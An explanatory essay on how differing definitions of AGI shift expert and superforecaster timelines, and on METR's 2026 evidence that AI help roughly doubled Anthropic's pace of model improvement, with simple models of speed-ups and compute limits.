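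In November, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the benchmark figure was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. By the OpenAI ratio, a model that can reliably do a 33-hour benchmark task can reliably do about an hour of a real researcher's work. Employees may well give the models awkward tasks and keep the simple ones, which would exaggerate the gap, but hardly by a factor of 33.

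Judgment seems to account for part of it. In the November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving here too. METR rated Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

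By then Astra had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried both models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The two new models led Epoch's index of benchmarks, but none of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. One research organisation's work is a small sample of the economy, but it is a more direct check on the charter's definition, "most economically valuable work", than a perfect score at unfamiliar games.

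## How the wording of AGI changes the dates experts give

In autumn 2023, AI researchers gave 2047 as the date when machines would outdo people at everything if the question was about tasks, but 2116 if it was about occupations. Both dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports a survey led by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that had asked similar questions in 2016 and 2022. The 2,778 respondents, 15% of those contacted, had recently published in one of six leading AI venues.

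The question about tasks defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The question about occupations defined "full automation of labor" as the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions covered what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and excluded jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

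Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ to each person's answers and averaged the curves:

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

The survey's median is the year in which $\bar F$ reaches 50%, which may differ from the typical respondent's own median. If two people give the event a 60% chance of happening by 2040 and a third gives it 5%, the average is 42%, so the group's median falls after 2040 even though two of the three expect the event sooner.

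| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (1,714 answers) | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labor (774 answers) | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

### A gap of 69 years

The two dates are hard to reconcile. If an occupation is a set of tasks, a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence. Anyone who gives high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047 should give full automation at least a 50% chance by then. A single unusual sample can't explain the gap, which exceeded sixty years in all three surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put full automation 122 years after its 2016 survey.

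Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. This probably explains little of the gap, because even the date for a 10% chance was four years away when the question was about tasks and fourteen when it was about occupations, and few people can have expected a catastrophe that soon.

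Another possibility is that people thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The survey contains some evidence against this. When respondents were asked to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77), then healthcare practitioners, managers and artists. If physical work were the obstacle, one would expect electricians and plumbers to lead the list, but they were not in the top five categories.

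The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, and then named the occupation they thought would be hardest to automate. Someone who has pictured a particular difficult job may well give a later date than someone asked about "every task". Respondents may also have estimated when automation would be adopted rather than when it would be feasible, despite the instructions, because "full automation of labor" sounds like a description of an economy.

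By contrast, a real change in the requirements can make almost no difference to the dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked when machines would be able to do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is much easier than beating everyone at everything, yet the median answer was 2060, against 2061 for the 2016 survey's stricter wording. The samples differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, many respondents seem to have a general idea of human-level AI in mind when they answer, and the examples they are shown seem to affect their dates more than the threshold does.

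### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the question. They asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half how likely the event was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% point for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second.

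Both forms of the question used the same definition. The 17-year difference between their answers is larger than the 13-year fall in the median between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The fall was still real, because both surveys combined the two forms, and even the longer 2023 estimate of 34 years was shorter than the combined 37 years of 2022. But the gap between one survey's "2040" and another's "2057" in a headline may come from how each survey asked the question.

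The 2023 answers are now mostly out of date. Respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In November 2025, experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) still gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's models solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in 2026.

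### A panel that votes on AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs that panel, surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others every month. It also asks superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. Its newest AGI dates come from answers collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

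- It can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", as people performed in 2025, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running it costs at most five times as much as equivalent human labour.

Experts and superforecasters predicted whether and when more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

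Those dates leave out the futures in which the panel never agrees this century. If $p$ is the chance that it does and $G(t)$ the chance that it has done so by year $t$, given that it eventually does, the overall chance by $t$ is

$$p \times G(t)$$

The experts' overall chance by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 50% = 40%. They also gave a conditional 75% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when $G$ is 62.5%, halfway between the two conditional figures, which happens in about 2057. So the summary "experts expect AGI by 2050" is about seven years earlier than their own numbers imply.

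The vote could also delay the date, because a system might satisfy both conditions for years before half the panel agreed that it had. The quarrel over Astra suggests that agreement could be slow. A footnote in the institute's announcement describes the target differently, as the first year a commercial system beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person alive is harder than beating the 90th percentile, so readers who go by the footnote will have a stricter target in mind than the one in the main text.

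Asking people to predict a panel's opinion has already caused one misreading. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panellists would say at the end of 2030 that "rapid" progress best described events. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After a reader objected, it corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*. The two claims are very different, because a panellist could be sure that 23% of her colleagues would choose "rapid" and equally sure that they would be wrong.

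An AGI date is also a poor guide to how much change someone expects. The 2026 survey used a scale on which agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. Experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040, but their median answers imply only about a 20% chance that the panel will recognise AGI by 2039. Means and medians aren't directly comparable, but many of these experts apparently think AI could matter as much as agriculture did without passing the institute's test.

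### The same forecasters, other questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 is a rare case of one group answering several versions of the AGI question. Its 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters, worked in teams and could win rewards for accuracy and good explanations. One question asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the superforecasters' median probabilities as 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. A straight line between the last two reaches 50% around 2077. The same method gives about 2056 for all experts.

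Letting one well-informed person decide whether AGI has arrived avoids arguments about thresholds, but forecasters then have to guess what he means by AGI. Another question in the tournament defined "advanced AI" by a mix of tests like those in Metaculus's two questions, without the robotics. Superforecasters gave a date of 2060 for it, and experts gave 2046.

A follow-up survey over the next few months defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The superforecasters gave this only a 13% chance by 2070, whereas their answers to the Bostrom question imply about 42% by that year, using the same straight-line interpolation. More people answered the follow-up and nobody paid them for accuracy, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. But the superforecasters' answers were also inconsistent within the follow-up. About 38%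 agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only 26% gave it at least even odds by 2070.

Samotsvety (2023), a small forecasting group with a good record on shorter-term questions, chose a less demanding target that January. To count as AGI, a system had to pass an adversarial Turing test against someone in the top 5% for general knowledge, who could consult experts. At least half the judges had to rate the machine as more human than at least a third of the human participants. The eight forecasters' median years ranged from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041. Using the median of those years instead of the average moves the date three years earlier, to 2038, because two late answers raise the average.

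### Milestones inside an AI company

The AI Futures Project, where Daniel Kokotajlo now works, mostly avoids the problem by naming several milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The engineers could still have useful work to do at that point. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for this milestone was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

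A Superhuman AI Researcher comes later, when a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, must be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and this is what the group means by AGI.

By November 2026 the dates were much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their main reason was new evidence from METR about the speed of research at Anthropic. They assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development. The AI Futures Project had explicitly adopted that assumption only in August, after noticing that its published explanation implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of its forecasters assumed there would be none.

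The table lists the forecasts by date. An asterisk marks a median estimated by drawing a straight line between published probabilities, and a dagger marks a median that applies only if the event happens before 2100.

| Forecast | Who answered, and when | What must be achieved | Does physical work count? | Feasible or deployed? | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | Machine-learning researchers, 2019 | Over 90% of paid tasks, better than the median worker | Yes | Feasible | 2060 |
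| Tournament, Bostrom question | Superforecasters, 2022 | Nick Bostrom affirms AGI | Bostrom decides | Bostrom decides | About 2077* |
| Tournament, "advanced AI" | Superforecasters, 2022 | Turing test, expert questions, programming and an Atari game | No | Publicly known system | 2060 |
| Tournament follow-up | Superforecasters, winter 2022–23 | Cheap AI fully substitutes for labour, or an equal transformation | Yes | Either | After 2070 |
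| Samotsvety | Eight forecasters, January 2023 | Turing test against a well-informed person with expert help | No | Feasible | 2041 |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | Yes | Feasible | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Yes | Feasible | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts, spring 2026 | 90th percentile on 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation | No | On sale, with a cost limit | 2050† |
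| Forecasting Research Institute | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | No | The same | 2047† |
| AI Futures Project, Automated Coder | Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2026 | AI worth more to a company than all its software engineers | No | Feasible | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, AI researcher | The group's forecasters, November 2026 | AI alone preferred to the best human researchers without AI | No | Feasible, with no slowdown | 2027 |
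| Lifland and colleagues, TED-AI | The group's forecasters, November 2026 | Top experts matched at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | Feasible, with no slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |

### One schedule, three dates for AGI

Two forecasters can agree about everything machines will be able to do and still give different dates for AGI. Suppose that Ana and Ben both expect this invented schedule:

| Year | What AI can do |
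|---|---|
| 2030 | Passes a long adversarial Turing test in a laboratory |
| 2032 | Beats 90th-percentile professionals on 90% of tasks in every desk job, at 20 times the cost of a person |
| 2034 | Does the same as a commercial product, at under five times the cost |
| 2043 | Does every desk task better and more cheaply than people |
| 2052 | Does every physical task better and more cheaply too |

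AGI arrives in 2030 by Samotsvety's definition, which uses the Turing test. It arrives in 2034 by the Forecasting Research Institute's conditions, or later if the panel is slow to agree, and in 2052 by the AI Impacts definition of high-level machine intelligence. If Ana uses the Turing test and Ben uses high-level machine intelligence, they will report timelines 22 years apart even though they agree about what will happen.

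Two forecasters can also give the same date while disagreeing about how fast AI will progress. Suppose Carla, forecasting at the end of 2026, expects every step to take twice as long as Ana does. She puts the Turing test at 2034, the commercial product at 2042 and the last physical task at 2078. If Carla defines AGI by the Turing test and Ben has switched to the institute's conditions, both say "2034", although Carla expects those conditions to be met in 2042, eight years later than Ben does.

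Write $T_A(d)$ for the date Ana gives under definition $d$, and $T_C(d)$ for Carla's. If Ana uses definition 1 and Carla uses definition 2, the difference between their dates splits into two parts:

$$T_C(d_2) - T_A(d_1) = \underbrace{T_A(d_2) - T_A(d_1)}_{\text{words}} + \underbrace{T_C(d_2) - T_A(d_2)}_{\text{world}}$$

If Ana takes AGI to mean passing the Turing test and Carla takes it to mean high-level machine intelligence, their dates are 48 years apart. On Ana's schedule, 22 of those years come from the different definitions and 26 from different expectations about the pace of progress. On Carla's slower schedule, the definitions account for 44 years and the expected pace for only four, because a change of definition moves the date further when progress is slower. It is therefore safer to ask both forecasters for dates under the same definition than to correct for the wording afterwards.

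Few public exchanges do this. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected reactions to METR's November report under headings that include "Time Until What?" The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. The AI Futures Project had expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Because these three dates are for different events, they don't show who thinks progress is fastest.

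### What remains when the words agree

The gap between the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and the AI Futures Project comes mostly from different expectations about what will happen, not from different definitions of AGI. Both definitions leave out physical work, and the AI Futures Project's TED-AI has to match top experts, a higher standard than the institute's 90th percentile. If wording were the main difference, the AI Futures date should be later, but it was about two decades earlier in the same spring. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's AGI median in January was December 2030, and the April update moved the group's medians about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 in his case. The institute's cost limit, its panel vote and its allowance for slowdowns might explain several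 years of the gap, but hardly twenty.

Metaculus's stricter question had a median of 2033 in February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. That was much closer to Kokotajlo's forecast than to the panel's.

Part of the disagreement is about what benchmark scores mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 scores about as well as people who expected it later. The two groups disagreed about how much the scores had to do with human-level AI, so they could still agree on what the scores would be. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away.

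Recent results favour the forecasters who expected faster progress, at least over short periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a good reason to discount the panel's caution about the next year or two. It is weaker evidence about 2050, since someone can underestimate progress in coding and still be right that other work will take much longer to automate.

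That possibility is the main point of *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). The AI Futures Project treats the step from a superhuman researcher to TED-AI as one more problem that AI research can solve. People with longer timelines usually reply that the step depends on things research can't easily speed up, such as collecting data in fields outside AI. Tadepalli finds this plausible but isn't sure. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, so on this view it could justify an earlier date for the superhuman researcher without changing the date for TED-AI.

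## Whether general models speed up the research that leads to AGI

METR's evidence moved so many forecasts because it concerned a cause of AI progress. A model that helps build its successor makes AGI arrive sooner, even if no forecast changes. General models could do this by taking over part of AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and finding errors. They could also earn revenue from many kinds of customers, which their makers can spend on computing power.

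A model's breadth affects both how much it can speed up AI research and how many customers it can attract. AI research involves many different tasks, so a program that speeds up only one of them leaves researchers waiting on the rest. A model that can draft contracts, answer customers and write software also has far more buyers than a program that only plays Go.

There is no evidence that Gato did either. It conversed badly and had copied its game and robotics skills from existing systems, so it could do little to help researchers build a better model. DeepMind presented it in a paper, not as a product. Its most plausible effect was to provide an idea for later models, which DeepMind used in RoboCat, but the stronger generalists that followed started from a different one. Grossman's claim that Gato "may have accelerated the timeline" therefore has almost no support in the causal sense. There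 is a much better case that the models of 2026 speed up AGI research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from training runs, the computing power they used, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

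*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The speed-up is the index's average yearly rise since October 2025 divided by its average yearly rise in the earlier period. METR put this ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so a year of progress at the new rate equals nearly two years at the earlier one. Other ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's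 earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

The evidence also depends heavily on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz notes that with only Anthropic's released models, one could still argue that progress was steady except for a single jump at Mythos. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument hard to defend.

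METR guessed that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought factors other than AI had mattered more in late 2025. AI still mostly assists people, and METR found that it couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

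Readers can't check the 80%, because it is a judgment based partly on unpublished evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It did so because this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. The 1.9, unlike the 80%, is a measurement, but its margin of error is wide.

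### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy had already committed the company to watching for such a speedup. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy's threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI's automation of research, rather than more computing or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

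Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version that METR read was less definite. It put the central estimate just below two and called that more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

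In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. The claim is therefore partly a forecast, not a second measurement of the twofold speed-up.

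### No significant speed-up at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind had reached a very different conclusion about itself a few weeks earlier. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some components with people still involved. AI wrote most of the company's production code. But about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's article "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" (October 2026). The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing and organisational investment.

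On 29 November the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of DeepMind, who called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) explains that by recursive self-improvement he meant AI systems that help researchers design, train and debug their successors. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

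The two companies' findings can both be true. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic has better internal models for research, or reorganised its work around them sooner. The difference may also be smaller than it looks, because a speed-up of 1.4, or the 1.1 at the bottom of METR's range, would be hard to distinguish from a steady trend on a noisy index.

Kavukcuoglu's remarks are harder to square with his own company's report, but a steady trend doesn't show that AI made no difference. One can split the change in pace into two factors:

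$$\frac{\text{pace now}}{\text{pace before}} = \frac{\text{pace now without AI}}{\text{pace before}} \times \frac{\text{pace now}}{\text{pace now without AI}}$$

Suppose good ideas have become harder to find, so that people alone would now advance at 0.7 times their old pace, and AI help multiplies that by 1.4. The overall pace is then 0.98 times the old one, which looks like no acceleration even though AI is responsible for a large part of the progress. The company's index measures the overall pace, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about something closer to the multiplier from AI help. He was also speaking after three more releases, and executives have reasons to sound more excited in a newspaper than in a safety document.

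### Eight years of work at double speed

If AGI is eight years of work away at the old pace and all of it speeds up by a factor of $s$, the work will take $8/s$ years. Across METR's range of estimates for $s$, that time varies widely: 7.3 years at 1.1, 5.7 at 1.4, 4.2 at 1.9 and 2.8 at 2.9.

AI saves less time if it speeds up only part of the work. If a fraction $f$ of the work goes $s$ times as fast and the rest goes no faster, the total is

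$$T = 8\left((1-f) + \frac{f}{s}\right)$$

If AI doubles the speed of half the work, eight years of work takes six. If AI does its half ten times faster, the total is 4.4 years, and even if it did that half instantly, the other half would still take four. Thomas Kwa of METR makes the same point about programming. If half of a team's time goes to necessary work other than coding, faster coding can at most double the team's output. This is probably the main reason a company can let AI write most of its code and see little change in its overall pace.

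Computing can hold research back too, because researchers need it to test their ideas. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the argument rests on a simple model from the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55}\, C^{0.45}$$

Here $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is the computing available for experiments. Doubling labour while computing stays the same multiplies the pace of progress by $2^{0.55}$, or 1.46, so eight years of software work would take 5.5 years. A company would need about 3.5 times as much labour to double the pace without more computing.

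Cotra guesses that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take about ten times as much research labour, as if each researcher did ten days' work in a day. Companies also improve models by training them on more computing each year. If the growth in training computing doesn't change, software progress has to go perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra treats labour and experiments as equally important, so the necessary increase in labour is the square of the increase in software progress. Allowing for some uncertainty about the speed-up, that comes to between four and nine times. Cotra raises the guess to about ten because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

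Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to tenfold. But people judge their own speed-ups badly. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. A year later, METR (2026) estimated that developers who returned for a second trial took 18% less time with AI (with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and that new recruits took 4% less. METR warned that the trial had probably missed the people and tasks that benefit most, and the tools have improved greatly since. The trials don't rule out a tenfold uplift in late 2026, but they are a good reason not to treat the staff reports as confirmation of one.

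Tadepalli objects that extra computing for experiments may explain some of the acceleration attributed to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* computing as the cause, but experiments also use computing, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more of it. Suppose software progress has doubled while research computing is 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been. The extra computing contributes a factor of $1.5^{0.45}$, or 1.2, so labour needs to have grown only 2.5-fold rather than 3.5-fold. With an adjustment of this kind, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

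If Anthropic bought the extra computing because AI had made it worth buying, AI still partly caused the speed-up. But a laboratory that had the same model and couldn't afford the extra computing would get a much smaller speed-up.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the findings are strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, but weaker evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more computing power. A twofold speed-up refutes the view that a shortage of computing power would stop extra labour from helping much, but the shortage could still limit progress later. METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the next year.

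That disagreement makes a large difference to timelines. If research ran at twice its old pace in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third, work that would have taken eight years at the old pace would take two years and three months. If the pace stayed at double, the same work would take four years. Cotra's headline extrapolation, superintelligence within a year, assumes that the acceleration compounds.

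### Revenue that pays for computing

The second route matters more if computing power is the bottleneck. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the computing power for experiments raises software progress by 37% even if nobody works faster, and larger training runs also improve models directly.

Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so much of the apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold each year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second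 and 6.4-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays constant.

Todd wondered whether Anthropic could keep up its tenfold growth once it made up most of the total. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about 12 times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, according to Fortune's "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter" (November 2026). But quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, and four quarters at 47% would multiply revenue by only 4.7.

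Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to about 13 years of revenue at $17 billion a quarter. These plans depend on revenue continuing to grow quickly, or on investors believing it will.

General models still accelerate progress this way, since investors would be unlikely to finance computing on this scale for a system that could only play Go. But this route is more easily disrupted than the research route, because the computing may never be built if sales disappoint, while a model that can already debug a training run will still be able to do so.

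### Extrapolating the length of tasks

A forecaster can sidestep all this modelling by extending the trend in time horizons. If the horizon is now $H_0$ and doubles every $D$ days, it reaches a target $H$ after

$$t = D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{H}{H_0}\right)$$

days. In August 2025 Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, assumed a doubling time of 170 days and calculated that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. Four years is 8.6 doublings, which multiply the horizon by nearly 390. If a working month is 167 hours, the starting point must have been about 26 minutes.

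The newest figures from Kinniment and colleagues imply a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that pace, the same 8.6 doublings take 2.6 years, and the target date moves from August 2029 to about March 2028. Starting from the models of November 2026 gives about the same date. If their 80% horizon is about eight hours, the illustrative figure for Astra, they are 4.4 doublings from a working month and reach that length in about March 2028.

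The choice of trend now matters less than it did. METR (2026) estimated in January that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days over the whole record. Even if progress slowed to that rate now, the 4.4 doublings needed to reach the target would be complete in spring 2029, a few months before Greenblatt's original date. In 2025 he gave only a 25% chance of reaching the target by the start of 2028, since this would have required a doubling time of 96 days. The recent pace is only slightly slower than that.

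If METR is right about Anthropic, models that can do about a week of work have already begun to produce the research speed-up that Greenblatt expected from models that can do month-long tasks. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

Combining the two kinds of evidence can count AI's help twice. If AI has already made research faster, the 110-day doubling time includes that speedup. A forecaster who extends the recent trend and then halves the remaining time because "AI is doubling the speed of research" applies the same speedup again. Only a further increase in research speed would bring the date forward from the one the trend gives.

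The post *METR Time Horizons* found a similar doubling time of 3.5 months. It lists three possibilities, at least one of which should hold: AI maxes out the benchmarks without becoming AGI, the fast pace is temporary, or AGI arrives in the late 2020s. The first deserves a good deal of weight because METR's tasks are mostly in software, where companies have concentrated their efforts.

In 2025, Greenblatt guessed that it would take about two years to get from month-long benchmark tasks to full automation of research engineering, even with AI's help, and another three to eighteen months to automate AI research as a whole. If AI can do month-long tasks by March 2028, those gaps put full automation of AI research between mid-2030 and late 2031. In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability of full automation by the end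 of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.
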